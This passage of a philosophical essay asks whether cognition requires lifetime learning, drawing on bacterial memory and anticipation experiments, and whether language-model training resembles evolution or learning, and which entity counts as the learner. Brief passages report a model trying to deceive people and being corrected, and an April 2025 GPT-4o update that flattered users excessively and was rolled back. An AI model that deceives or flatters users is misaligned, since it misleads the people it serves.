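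*Learning from Adversity?* (Bourret 2017) discusses later experiments in which Gao and colleagues found that starvation also reduces cells' overall gene expression. This counteracts the larger stock of signalling proteins, so the net response is about the same whether or not the cells have starved before. If so, the cells carry a trace of their past that makes little difference to what they do. Since the lifetime-learning criterion requires changed behaviour, the phosphate experiment is weaker evidence of bacterial learning than it seems when cited alone.

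Traces of past conditions can also last much longer than an hour. Lyon describes an experiment on *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium that can become a tough, dormant spore when food runs out. The experimenters grew some populations on rich food and others on less rich food, then moved them all to the same starvation medium. Cells from the less rich food grew fast and soon started making an enzyme that breaks down new food sources, while cells from the rich food did neither for many hours. Some differences lasted up to 36 hours.

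A population's average response may become faster only because its slower cells have died or fallen behind in dividing. Tracking single cells rules this out. Carnegie Mellon University's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* describes how Josiah Kratz and colleagues trapped individual *E. coli* in tiny channels, switched their nutrients between rich and poor, and measured each cell's growth. Cells used to rapid switching adjusted more quickly than cells used to slow switching. The team's *Power-law memory governs bacterial adaptation and learning in fluctuating environments* attributes this to the ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, which settle at a range of speeds after a change, so older conditions still influence growth alongside recent ones. The paper also relates its chemical model to recurrent neural networks, which carry a state from one step to the next,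 and identifies a minimal network that can adapt and learn in the same way.

It is not always clear whether these cells are using their own experience or their ancestors'. *E. coli* can divide every 30 to 60 minutes in good conditions, and each daughter cell inherits some of its mother's proteins, so a cell may respond to a shortage that only its grandmother went through. Lambert and Kussell (2014), in *Memory and Fitness Optimization of Bacteria under Fluctuating Environments*, found such an effect when they switched *E. coli* between glucose and lactose in cycles lasting between one and ten generations. Cells passed proteins for using lactose to their descendants, which greatly shortened the descendants' delay in responding when lactose came back.

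This inheritance does not require natural selection, because the mother cell passes the proteins on directly, but the descendant is not learning from its own experience either. Lyon holds that memory and learning can take place within an organism's life or across generations. Requiring that an individual learn from its own experience would exclude some of the evidence for bacterial memory, as well as the anticipation that bacteria acquire over hundreds of generations.

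### A test between the two readings

Ginsburg and Jablonka (2009), in *Epigenetic learning in non-neural organisms*, propose a test of learning that is stricter than the broad reading but that a single cell might still pass. On their account, learning requires latency and recall as well as a lasting trace. An input first sets off a response. When the input has gone, the response stops, but a physical trace remains and alters the threshold for responding. When the input returns, the response comes more readily or takes less input to produce. In vaccination, for example, the immune system reacts to the vaccine, settles down, and then responds faster if the real infection arrives years later. Ginsburg and Jablonka say their characterisation applies to immune systems and sophisticated machines such as robots, as well as to animals with neurons.

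The thermostat fails this test because the heater stays on after the cold spell that started it, with no quiet interval followed by a readier response. Chemotaxis is doubtful because the methyl tags follow the concentration up and down, so the trace disappears soon after the attractant does. The phosphate cells would pass if their second response is faster overall, because the extra proteins outlast the first response and are still there when phosphate next runs short.

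Ginsburg and Jablonka are better known for a much more demanding standard, unlimited associative learning, which they set out in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). An animal capable of it can learn about new combinations of features, for example that flowers that are both blue and striped contain nectar, although plain blue flowers and striped yellow ones do not. It can also connect a signal with an outcome that comes after a delay, and build new associations on old ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose this ability as a marker of minimal consciousness, the simplest form of subjective experience, and accept that simpler kinds of learning occur without consciousness and even without neurons.

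### Accounts that test for something else

Philosophers looking for a single mark of cognition have often chosen something other than learning, and *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* gives representational states as one example. In *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (2006), Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken choose sensorimotor coordination. An organism has this when, as part of keeping itself alive, it acts to change its relation to its surroundings and so changes what it senses next. *E. coli* qualifies through chemotaxis, since swimming changes the concentrations it then detects. A cell that only switches on genes for digesting lactose has adjusted its metabolism, which they regard as a more basic kind of adaptation.

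This account counts bacterial chemotaxis as cognition, although it is doubtful that chemotaxis is learning. Chemotaxis needs a short memory, but the account does not require the cell to learn. The phosphate response is a better candidate for learning, but the account ranks it below chemotaxis as cognition. It looks like a metabolic adjustment, because the cell makes an enzyme and stays where it is. Lyon doubts that anyone can draw a firm line between metabolic and cognitive functions, even in humans, whose immune systems take part in normal memory and learning.

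Keijzer (2021) has since proposed a wider category, cobolism, which covers all the ways an organism's structures, processes and surroundings help maintain its metabolism. It applies to both bacteria and humans. Neither proposal uses learning as its criterion, but both tie cognition to a living body, so a language model would not qualify under either, however much it learned.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux sets a stricter criterion, again without making learning the test. In *The Four Realms of Existence* (2023), he reserves cognition for animals that form internal models of the world and use them to decide what to do. To tell such an animal from one that acts out of habit, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for a particular food, make it ill after it eats that food somewhere else, and then return it to the lever without giving it food. A rat with a model of what the lever brings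 immediately presses less, while a rat acting out of habit presses as before, because pressing has not yet had a bad result.

Both rats have learned to press the lever, but only the first is using a model. So for LeDoux, the kind of conditioning in Lyon's narrow entry is not enough for cognition. It may not be necessary either, because cognition in his account depends on having and using a model. An animal normally has to learn what its own surroundings are like, however.

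In *On Having No Head* (2016), František Baluška, a plant biologist, and Levin set no threshold for cognition and decline to define exactly when a word such as "knowledge" is appropriate. They would let biologists use cognitive terms wherever treating living systems as information processors helps to predict and control them. On this policy, learning matters only if describing the system as a learner is useful. That suits laboratory work, but an engineer could justify cognitive terms for many machines in the same way, so the policy cannot settle a dispute between people who agree on how a system behaves but disagree about whether it is cognitive.

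### Hayles's five criteria

The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles explicitly requires learning for cognition, and she also applies her criteria to language models. Her *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)* holds that an organism's behaviour counts as cognitive only if it shows sensing, interpreting, flexible responding, anticipating and learning. Interpreting involves choosing between options, so an organism can get it wrong. Learning means being able to change behaviour as a result of earlier experiences. The five criteria are meant to separate cognition from fixed, automatic adaptations and from devices that work only by automatic feedback.

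Hayles tests the criteria on an experiment that the physiologist Eduard Pflüger devised in 1853. He removed the brains of frogs and put acid-soaked paper on their bellies. A frog would try to wipe the acid off with one leg, and if he cut that leg off, it used the other. Hayles classes this behaviour as non-cognitive because she sees no flexibility, anticipation or learning in it. But switching legs looks somewhat flexible, so her verdict depends heavily on the other two criteria. Wiping off acid also gives a frog little chance to show whether it can learn.

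Hayles requires only modest learning. She accepts evidence from an experiment in which Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped sensitive plants, which fold their leaves when disturbed. The plants stopped folding their leaves, and still kept them open when dropped after a month without disturbance. This is habituation, the fading of a response to a harmless stimulus, and it meets the broad reading but not the narrow one. Hayles also cites evidence that pea plants can learn by association. Another researcher could not reproduce that result, and Gagliano and colleagues attributed the failure to a difference in lighting.

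Hayles concludes that language models meet her criteria in a modified form. For example, a language model cannot sense the servers it runs on, so she says it senses a conceptual environment made up of the representations it constructs from human texts. Its responses are flexible because they vary with context, and it can anticipate how people are likely to react. She thinks it has clearly learned from experience, because its ability to learn enables it to use language as people do.

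The learning in that last step is training. The flexible responses come later, after the model's developers have frozen its weights. A sensitive plant that gets used to being dropped meets the criteria for sensing, responding and learning over the same few hours, whereas Hayles's evidence that language models meet them comes from two different periods. She could reply that a grown dog still uses the tricks it learned as a puppy, but this defence works for a language model only if training was similarly part of its life.

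Hayles counts an anticipatory response that bacteria acquire over generations as a genetic adaptation and not as fully cognitive behaviour, although elsewhere she speaks of what a species has learned over evolutionary time. By the stricter standard, training supports her verdict only if it is more like an individual's learning than like evolution. She could appeal instead to what a model picks up during a conversation, but then she would need to show that a change of state can be learning when the weights stay the same.

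### The accounts compared

The table also includes *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, which comes close to requiring learning.

| Account | Is learning required? | How strong must it be? | Must it occur within an individual life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shettleworth | No; it is one example of a cognitive process | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Lyon | Not stated as a condition; it is one of eight capacities | Broad: any change of behaviour modulated by experience | No; it can also occur across generations |
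| *On Having No Head* | No; cognitive terms apply where they help with prediction and control | No minimum | No |
| Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken | No; the test is sensorimotor coordination | No minimum, though chemotaxis uses a brief memory | No |
| LeDoux | Not as the test, which is the use of internal models | Conditioning alone is not enough | Not as the test, though animals normally build their models from experience |
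| Ginsburg and Jablonka, on unlimited associative learning | It is a marker of minimal consciousness, not a test of cognition | Stronger than simple conditioning | Yes |
| *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* | Yes, or at least modification by past interactions | Broad | Yes; the interactions are the system's own |
| Hayles | Yes | Broad; habituation is enough | Yes for organisms; for language models she counts training |

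## Is training more like evolution or like learning in a lifetime?

Hayles counts training as a language model's learning, which works only if training is part of the model's own lifetime. Some machine-learning researchers instead compare training to the evolution that precedes an animal's lifetime. On that view, a frozen network has inherited a lot but has not yet learned anything itself. Engineers' use of the word "learning" for training doesn't settle the question. Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that they use it differently from psychologists and neuroscientists, who mean a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. Engineers mean extracting statistical regularities from data and storing them in a network's parameters, and evolution might do something similar with genes.

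### The case for evolution

Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, lists several ways this differs from human learning. A network trains first and runs afterwards, while people have no separate training phase. Pretraining uses vastly more text than an equally fluent person ever encounters. People can learn a skill from an explanation or a few examples, but adding one to a network by changing its weights takes a large dataset. Training on a new skill can also ruin an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, whereas human skills fade slowly.

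Buckman argues that gradient descent should be compared to human evolution, not to human learning, which he likens to what a model does with its context window. Evolution and pretraining are both slow and use a lot of resources, and both compress an enormous amount of experience into what each individual starts with, whether DNA or weights. Many conversations can then begin from the same weights, as identical twins begin from the same genes. Catastrophic forgetting has a counterpart too, since, as one reader of the essay noted, our ancestors lost the ability to breathe underwater after they left the sea.

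Zador's paper gives the analogy some biological support. He cites a system that trained on more than ten million labelled examples to answer questions about images. A child asking a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to hear that many answers. Many animals have far less time to learn than children do. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, and that inborn wiring also lets animals learn the rest quickly. Rats, for example, have an inborn tendency to form place cells, neurons that become active in a particular spot, but the spots depend on where the rat has been.

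A network that starts from random weights has none of this wiring, so its training has to supply both what the rat inherited and what the rat learned in its lifetime. Zador's argument therefore explains why training needs so much data, but it implies that training substitutes for lifetime learning as well as evolution.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) by Brown, Mann and colleagues, which introduced GPT-3, treats pretraining as a form of meta-learning. Gradient descent is the outer loop, and in-context learning, which runs within a single text, is the inner loop. Buckman's analogy compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to a lifetime. However, a slow loop and the faster one inside it can both occur within one lifetime. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of small problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always had food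 under it. At first the monkeys needed many tries to learn each pair. Eventually they almost always chose correctly on the second try, because the first had shown them where the food was. Each monkey had learned how to learn this kind of problem.

### Two ways to change a weight

A network with a single weight can show how gradient descent differs from natural selection. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight *w*, and the correct output for an input of 2 is 3, so the best weight is 1.5. The error is the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs.

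Gradient descent needs only one network, which might start with a weight of 0.5.

1. The network outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the error is (1 − 3)² = 4.
2. The training program calculates how the error would respond to a tiny change in the weight. This slope, or gradient, is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error.
3. The program moves the weight against the slope by a small fraction of it, here 0.05. The new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9.
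4. The same network now outputs 1.8, and its error has fallen to 1.44. The program repeats the steps from there.

In general, each weight *w* is updated by the rule *w* ← *w* − η ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η is the fraction of the slope ∂*E*/∂*w* subtracted from the weight. For a network with billions of weights, the back-propagation algorithm calculates all the slopes by working backwards through the layers.

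Natural selection needs several networks that differ, for instance with weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

1. They output 0.6, 1, 1.2 and 1.6, with errors of 5.76, 4, 3.24 and 1.96.
2. The two with the largest errors leave no offspring.
3. The other two leave two offspring each, with small random changes to the weight that may help or harm.
4. The average weight rises from 0.55 to about 0.7, although no network's weight changed during its life.

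The second procedure does not calculate which direction to change each weight. The population improves because the worse networks leave no descendants, as with Dennett's Darwinian creatures.

Buckman replies in a footnote that, under certain assumptions, evolution also follows a gradient. A standard equation in genetics expresses this:

Δ*z̄* = *V* × ∂ ln *W̄* / ∂*z̄*

Here *z̄* is the population's average for some trait, *V* is the heritable variation in that trait, and *W̄* is average fitness. Selection moves the average towards higher fitness, just as gradient descent moves a weight towards lower error. But if all the members of a population are the same, *V* is zero and selection cannot change the average until new variants appear, whereas gradient descent works on a single network, with no variation.

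### The case for a lifetime

Pretraining follows the first procedure. It changes one set of weights in response to the errors they produce, and each correction builds on the previous ones. It doesn't require discarding some networks and copying others. If learning differs from evolution in that it changes an individual rather than a line of descent, pretraining counts as learning.

Sober's distinction between explaining a population and explaining an individual also suggests that training is more like learning in a lifetime. A trained network connects "the capital of France" with "Paris" because its own errors on texts about France shifted its weights. That explains why this particular network is wired as it is, so gradient descent has the feature that Dretske valued in learning.

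Some brain theorists also describe gradient descent as happening within a lifetime. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* models an agent that samples data from its environment during its lifetime and changes its parameters to bring its behaviour closer to its objectives. It is unsettled whether real brains do anything like this, and *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* treats how a brain could implement back-propagation as an open question. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who uses networks as models of the brain, but the lifetime-learning criterion cannot require a brain's particular method of learning, because bacteria might also meet it.

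*Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the user CuriousApe11 (2023), makes a more pointed criticism of the evolution analogy. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, its starting connections and the rules by which experience changes them. In machine learning, people choose the counterparts of all three: an architecture such as the transformer, a method for setting the random starting weights, and gradient descent itself. So gradient descent corresponds to the brain's learning rules, which evolution produced, and the engineers' work is the closest counterpart to evolution.

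Steven Byrnes, replying to CuriousApe11, agrees that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but mentions a rival school, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, that gives lifetime learning a smaller part. This disagreement affects the analogy because, if Zador is right that most of what an animal can do is inborn, training does work that evolution does in nature, though by a different method. Buckman compares the roles of the two processes, while his critics compare their mechanisms. The mechanism matters more for the lifetime-learning criterion, because the criterion depends on whether the system changed through its own experience, and a process can prepare a system for life whether or not that happens.

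### What fits in a genome

Buckman admits one weakness in his analogy: large models already have more parameters than human DNA has room for. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits to record, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Llama-3-70B, the model in the conversation about Turin, has 140 gigabytes of weights, about 175 times as much.

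A genome could not hold what a large model holds, because its 0.8 gigabytes could not fit the plots of thousands of novels along with the instructions for building a body. Evolution also had no opportunity to store such things, since nearly all of them are far too recent. A model's knowledge of particular facts is therefore much more like what people learn than what they inherit.

The ratio of 175 does not measure how much more the model knows, because a file's size sets only an upper limit on how much it contains. Engineers often store a model's weights at 4 bits each instead of 16, which shrinks 140 gigabytes to 35 and usually does little harm. A reader of Buckman's essay suggests that the "real" core of a large model is much smaller than its parameter count, because engineers choose densely connected layers for fast computation. The genome's size may also overstate its content, since much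 of the human genome has no known function.

Treating a genome as the counterpart of a set of weights is also a problem. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and something like 100 trillion connections. Listing only which neuron each connection leads to would take about 37 bits per connection, or some 460 terabytes. The genome is more than half a million times smaller, so it can only contain rules for wiring up a brain. Zador calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck". An embryo grows a brain by following these rules, and experience adjusts the result.

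Training has no such stage of growth. It sets every weight directly, and the network runs with exactly those weights. The weights are therefore more like the connections in an adult brain, which reflect both ancestry and experience, than like a genome. This comparison doesn't settle how much of the training was like learning in a lifetime.

### Bacteria that prepare for what comes next

Some bacteria respond to one condition by preparing for another that usually follows it. If training were like evolution, a frozen network would be like these bacteria.

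When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth it warms up immediately, and later, in the gut, it runs short of oxygen. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (2008), Tagkopoulos and two colleagues tested whether the cells use warmth as an early warning of low oxygen. They warmed cultures from 25°C to 37°C while keeping oxygen plentiful, and measured gene activity across the genome. The cells still turned down the genes they use for living on oxygen. Overall, the response to oxygen loss had a correlation of 0.39 with the response to warming (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.11 for osmotic stress and −0.06 for ultraviolet light.

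The link between the two responses was probably an adaptation to the usual order of events, rather than just a result of shared machinery, because it could be undone quickly. The team grew the bacteria in conditions that reversed the usual pattern, with oxygen rising 40 minutes after the temperature did. The bacteria became much fitter in fewer than a hundred generations, and their growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than half. In the evolved strain, the correlation between the two responses, measured 44 minutes after warming, was 0.06 instead of 0.39.

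In *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009) found a similar link between two sugars. In the gut, *E. coli* meets lactose first and maltose later. Lactose partly switches on the cell's genes for digesting maltose, but maltose does not switch on the genes for lactose. Zimmer, in *Microcosm Week How E. coli Sees the Future*, reports that cells exposed to lactose first also grew faster on maltose. After 500 generations with lactose and no maltose, the bacteria had stopped preparing for maltose, although they could still digest it. Mitchell's team also found one-way preparation in wine yeast. Heat comes early in fermentation and switches on genes for coping with later stresses.

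Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009) likens the loss of the maltose response to Pavlov's dogs, which gradually stopped salivating at the bell when no food followed. The results look alike, but each dog changed within its own lifetime, whereas the bacteria that ignored the cue were remote descendants of the ones that had responded to it. As Yitzhak Pilpel, who led the research, put it, "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning".

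Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, created a link of this kind where none had existed. In their mathematical model, anticipation was most likely to evolve if being unprepared was very harmful, so they paired a harmless sugar, rhamnose, with paraquat, a weedkiller that damages cells. Three lines of bacteria alternated between 12 hours with rhamnose and 12 hours with paraquat for about 850 generations. Three control lines had only rhamnose and three had only paraquat.

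The experimenters then grew cells from every line with or without rhamnose and moved them all to paraquat. In all three alternating lines, cells that had just been in rhamnose grew faster in paraquat than cells that had not. No control line showed this advantage. The alternating lines did not have it at 300 generations, but two of the three did at 600. Rhamnose had also come to activate *soxS*, a gene that helps cells cope with the kind of damage paraquat causes.

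Other results suggest that such links are far from universal. In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) predicted which of seven nutrients should act as cues for others, based on where each is found in the gut. Only 67 per cent of the predictions were right. Galactose comes before maltose, for example, but it suppresses the maltose genes. The researchers produced mutants with the missing link and found them 12 to 20 per cent less fit than ordinary cells, so in this case preparing does more harm than good. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a search through 203 pairs of conditions in a different bacterium, *Shewanella oneidensis*, which found only two statistically significant candidates for such links. The stronger candidate may only mean that the cells cannot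 tell two similar foods apart.

### Did the cell learn, or the lineage?

The rhamnose experiment is an unusually clear case of evolution rather than learning in a lifetime. Paraquat followed rhamnose once a day, and the cells divided six or seven times in each 12-hour phase, so no cell lived long enough to encounter the pairing twice, and none could have learned it from repeated experience. The lineage acquired the link through mutation and selection, and each cell in the evolved lines inherited it.

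Researchers sympathetic to bacterial cognition differ over what to call this. Tagkopoulos's team called the temperature response associative learning. Lyon allows that learning can take place across generations but leaves open whether such cases are "genuine conditioning". Westerhoff, Brooks and colleagues (2014), in *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, say microbes are capable of associative learning but add that the learning in this example happens on an evolutionary timescale. They leave to future research whether a single bacterium can learn associations in its own lifetime.

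It seems best to credit the cell with the anticipation and its lineage with acquiring it. The cell prepares for maltose when it detects lactose, and for Lyon anticipation is one of the capacities that make up cognition. But the cell did not change its behaviour through its own experience, so it fails the lifetime-learning criterion in this respect. If training were a form of evolution, a frozen network would be in the same position, able to predict a great deal but only because of its ancestors' history.

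That conclusion assumes that evolving and learning are different, which Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry dispute in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). They argue that evolution can learn in the technical sense, because selection acts on the connections between genes as well as on the genes. For example, if an animal's habitat sometimes favours four long legs and sometimes four short ones, but never a mixture, selection may favour connections that make all four legs vary together. If the habitat later favours medium legs, a single mutation can change all four, and the lineage adapts faster than if each leg had to change separately. The lineage has then generalised from past environments to a new one, as a trained network generalises from its examples.

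If they are right, calling training evolution does not show that it isn't a kind of learning. But their argument treats the lineage as the learner and adds nothing to the individual animal's experience. A defender of frozen networks who relied on it would have to treat a series of networks as the learner, and would still need to show that the network in use had itself learned something.

In animals, the two processes also affect each other. In the 1890s the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others proposed that learning can steer evolution without changing the learner's genes, an idea now called the Baldwin effect. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Their simulated organisms had 20 connections, each of which could be on or off, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations was useful. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections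 did no better than one with none, so selection could favor only organisms born with all 20. Hinton and Nowlan then let genes leave some connections undecided, so that each organism could try up to 1,000 random settings during its life. Organisms born with more correct connections tended to find the combination sooner and leave more offspring, so correct inborn settings spread through the population over the generations.

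The organisms in this simulation passed on their genes but not the settings they had found. The inner loop of pretraining is similar. When a text ends, the model's state disappears but its weights carry over, and gradient descent has made them slightly better at using the start of a text to predict the rest. This is the best support for Buckman's analogy, because the weights are roughly like an animal's inherited wiring and the state is roughly like what the animal learns. The analogy is weaker for the outer loop, where each change to the weights becomes the starting point for the next, so the network keeps what it acquires, as a learner does.

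### Where both comparisons fail

Some features of training have no good parallel in either evolution or learning in a lifetime. Developers can copy a fully trained network exactly, train two copies differently, or start a successor from the old weights. In evolution, offspring don't normally inherit what their parents learned, and during a lifetime, an individual can't split into two copies that go on to learn different things.

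Large training runs also combine experience in a way that animals cannot. Many processors work on different texts at once, using copies of the same weights, and the training program averages their corrections into a single update. It is as if a thousand people each read a different book and all woke up the next day having learned a little from every one. This differs from natural selection because no copy is eliminated, but it also differs from ordinary learning in an individual's lifetime because each copy learns from what the others read.

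Pretraining is also odd because the network is corrected when it predicts the wrong word, but its prediction has no effect on which text it sees next. A child who reaches for a cup, by contrast, may knock it over, and will then see and hear the result. Pretraining is still experience in the thin sense of input that changes the system, but it lacks the exchange between action and surroundings that van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken take to be the basis of cognition.

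Later training by reward supplies some of that exchange. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a checking program gives +1 to the two that are right and −1 to the other six. The average reward is −0.5, so the right answers are 1.5 above average and the wrong ones 0.5 below. A common method then changes each weight in proportion to

*A* × ∂ log *P*(answer) / ∂*w*

summed over the eight answers, where *A* is an answer's reward minus the average and *P* is the probability that the model gave to that answer. The right answers become more likely and the wrong ones less so.

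This procedure includes variation and selection, but the variation is in the behaviour of one network, so the network is more like Dretske's rat, which happened to press the lever and got food, than like a population of bacteria. Unlike the rat, the model may produce the eight answers in parallel, with no memory of one while it writes another. Even so, the network changes because of the consequences of what it did. Reward training therefore has a better claim than pretraining to be learning from experience, although developers normally finish both before they release the model.

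## Whose lifetime counts: the model's, the conversation's or the agent's?

Training can satisfy the lifetime-learning criterion only if the individual that developers train is the same one that people later use. A dog is obviously the same individual after training, but it is less clear what the individual is in the case of a language model. A company may keep one file of weights, run copies of it on thousands of machines and serve a million conversations at once. The product may also keep its name when a new model replaces the old one. When a user mentions that her sister has moved to Turin, one conversation changes but the file does not, and a note may go into a database. We therefore have to specify which of these things "the system" is before we can say whether it has learned from its own experience.

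The lifetime that counts could belong to at least five things: the weights, a running instance, a conversation, an agent made of a model plus its stored memory, and a succession of models under one name.

### Which of them does a user talk to?

Philosophers have mostly approached the problem by asking what users are talking to. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his three reasons for ruling out the model. First, it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere. Second, its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no coherent character fits all of it. The third reason, which is close to the worry about frozen weights, is that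 the model doesn't change over time, whereas a running instance changes during a conversation.

Chalmers requires an interlocutor to actually process what the user types, last through the conversation, form a single system, and have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. He uses "belief" and "desire" loosely, for whatever makes behaviour interpretable in those terms. None of these requirements concerns learning, so the entity a user talks to may not be the one that learned language.

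Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* suggests that there may be no single answer. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that grow from one root system. Each tree looks like an individual because the rest remain standing when it is cut down, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. An AI could similarly be a single conversation, everything that runs on the same weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates. Asking the model would not settle the matter. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites work by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues showing that how an AI's identity is framed can influence both its behaviour and its reports about itself.

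A defender of frozen networks may choose the model, the conversation or the agent as the individual that learns. The criterion requires the experience and the changed behaviour to belong to the same individual, so the defender must use the same choice for both.

### The weights

Strictly speaking, a file of weights cannot learn, because it is a particular list of numbers and changing one of them produces a different list. If anything learns during training, it is a network that persists while its weights change, as a manuscript remains the same manuscript through many drafts. The network's life begins when the training program sets its random starting weights. It has no natural end, because a company can store the file for ten years and then run it again with nothing lost.

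The model's lifetime includes training, so the network learned a great deal early on. But it learns nothing from use, and the news about Turin did not change its weights.

### An instance or a conversation

Beckmann and Butlin give two reasons not to identify an instance with a machine. A company may send successive messages in one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may process many conversations at once. They prefer what they call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware. Its life begins when it processes its first tokens, long after training has finished, so anything it learns must be held in its state.

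The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any individual lasts even that long. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of their weights link successive forward passes (runs of the network that each produce one token), and that this is not enough for a subject to persist. An individual that lasted for a single pass could not learn, because it would have no later chance to act differently.

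Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored keys and values provide much richer links. In Llama-3-70B, a prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links, with 8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens. Some of them seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" had appeared before it wrote the first word of that line.

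Birch could answer that all of this can be recomputed from the transcript and the weights. That may matter for whether there is a persisting subject, but it matters much less for whether the instance has learned. The instance names Turin's airport because of what it processed earlier, whether its cache survived or the software rebuilt it.

One conversation can involve more than one instance if a product switches models partway through. Suppose a fast model receives the message about Turin, and the software sends the question about airports to a slower one. The slower model has to process the whole transcript itself, because the stored keys and values work only with the weights that produced them. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that one individual has replaced another, because the new model may form quite different states from the same words. For instance, if the new model took over the rhyme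 after "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit".

Chalmers holds that the individual survives the switch because it is a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversational history of the one before. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a critical blog post, quotes him as calling this "roughly a 'memory' relation". The post objects that someone could alternate between two models at every token and probably still get coherent text. It concludes that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens. But the example seems to help Chalmers, because if the text stays coherent while the models keep changing, the shared history must account for much of that coherence.

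On either view, something found out where the sister lives. If Chalmers is right, the same individual received the news and answered the question. If Beckmann and Butlin are right, the second model found out by reading a record of what the user had told the first. Reading a record is also an experience, so the dispute affects only whose experience it was.

### A model with a memory

Some products save notes from one conversation and add them to the next. One can treat the model and its notes as a single agent, whose life begins when someone sets up the memory and ends when someone deletes it. This life may last for years and include thousands of conversations, but it excludes training, which produced the model before the agent existed. A change in the notes that alters later behaviour could count as learning, although it is disputed whether the notes are the agent's own memory or just documents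 it consults.

The memory matters more to this kind of life than a recognisable character does. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new entity, which he calls "Aura", has emerged from their long conversations with a language model. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who loses her account, starts again with the same model and prompts it back into the Aura character. They find it natural to say that she has, to some extent, recovered the Aura she knew. The character can return because it comes from the weights, which are still there. But the new Aura would know nothing she had told the old one, because that was stored in the account she lost.

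### A succession of models

Gunnar_Zarncke, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests that a lineage of models can learn even if no single model does, in one large step at each release. Zarncke imagines a cognitive scientist who knows nothing about language models and observes ChatGPT over several years. The scientist would see it try things such as deceiving people, receive downvotes and corrections, and do those things less often. Zarncke answers the objection that the developers made the changes by treating the whole organisation as the system that learns, with the developers "just cogs pushing the learning forward".

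In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. People complained, and within days the company restored the previous version. ChatGPT's behaviour had changed because of its consequences, as Zarncke's scientist would expect, but the restored weights predated the episode and were unaffected by it. Only OpenAI's staff and records retained whatever the company learned.

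Retraining is a better case for Zarncke. If a company trains a successor on users' ratings of the old model's answers, the consequences of the old model's behaviour shape the new weights. If the developers start from the old weights, the same network has had another round of training and has learned from its use, only with a delay. If they start from random weights, the successor has learned from a record of another network's mistakes, as a new employee might learn from a file of complaints about a predecessor.

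In either case, a release does not learn while it is in use. An organisation that includes its developers can certainly learn, but that result is trivial because the developers are people. A car maker also learns when its engineers redesign the brakes after a recall, but that is no reason to call the car cognitive.

| Candidate | Life begins | Life ends | Is training part of it? | What could count as learning |
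|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | With the random starting weights | When someone deletes the last copy | Yes, if the network persists while its weights change | Changes to the weights in training, but nothing in use |
| A running instance | With the first tokens it processes | When the conversation ends or the model changes | No | Changes in its state |
| A conversation | With the first message | When nobody can continue it | No | The effect of earlier messages on later replies, even across models |
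| A model plus stored memory | When someone sets up the memory | When someone deletes the memory | No; it produced one part beforehand | Notes that change later behaviour |
| A succession of models | With the first release or its training | When the company stops making successors | Yes, repeatedly | Changes between releases that result from earlier use |

### Did the copy learn, or did it inherit?

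Suppose a company trains a model, then copies the file to another machine and starts a conversation with the copy. The user asks for the capital of France, and the copy answers "Paris". It is natural to say that the original learned this fact and the copy inherited it.

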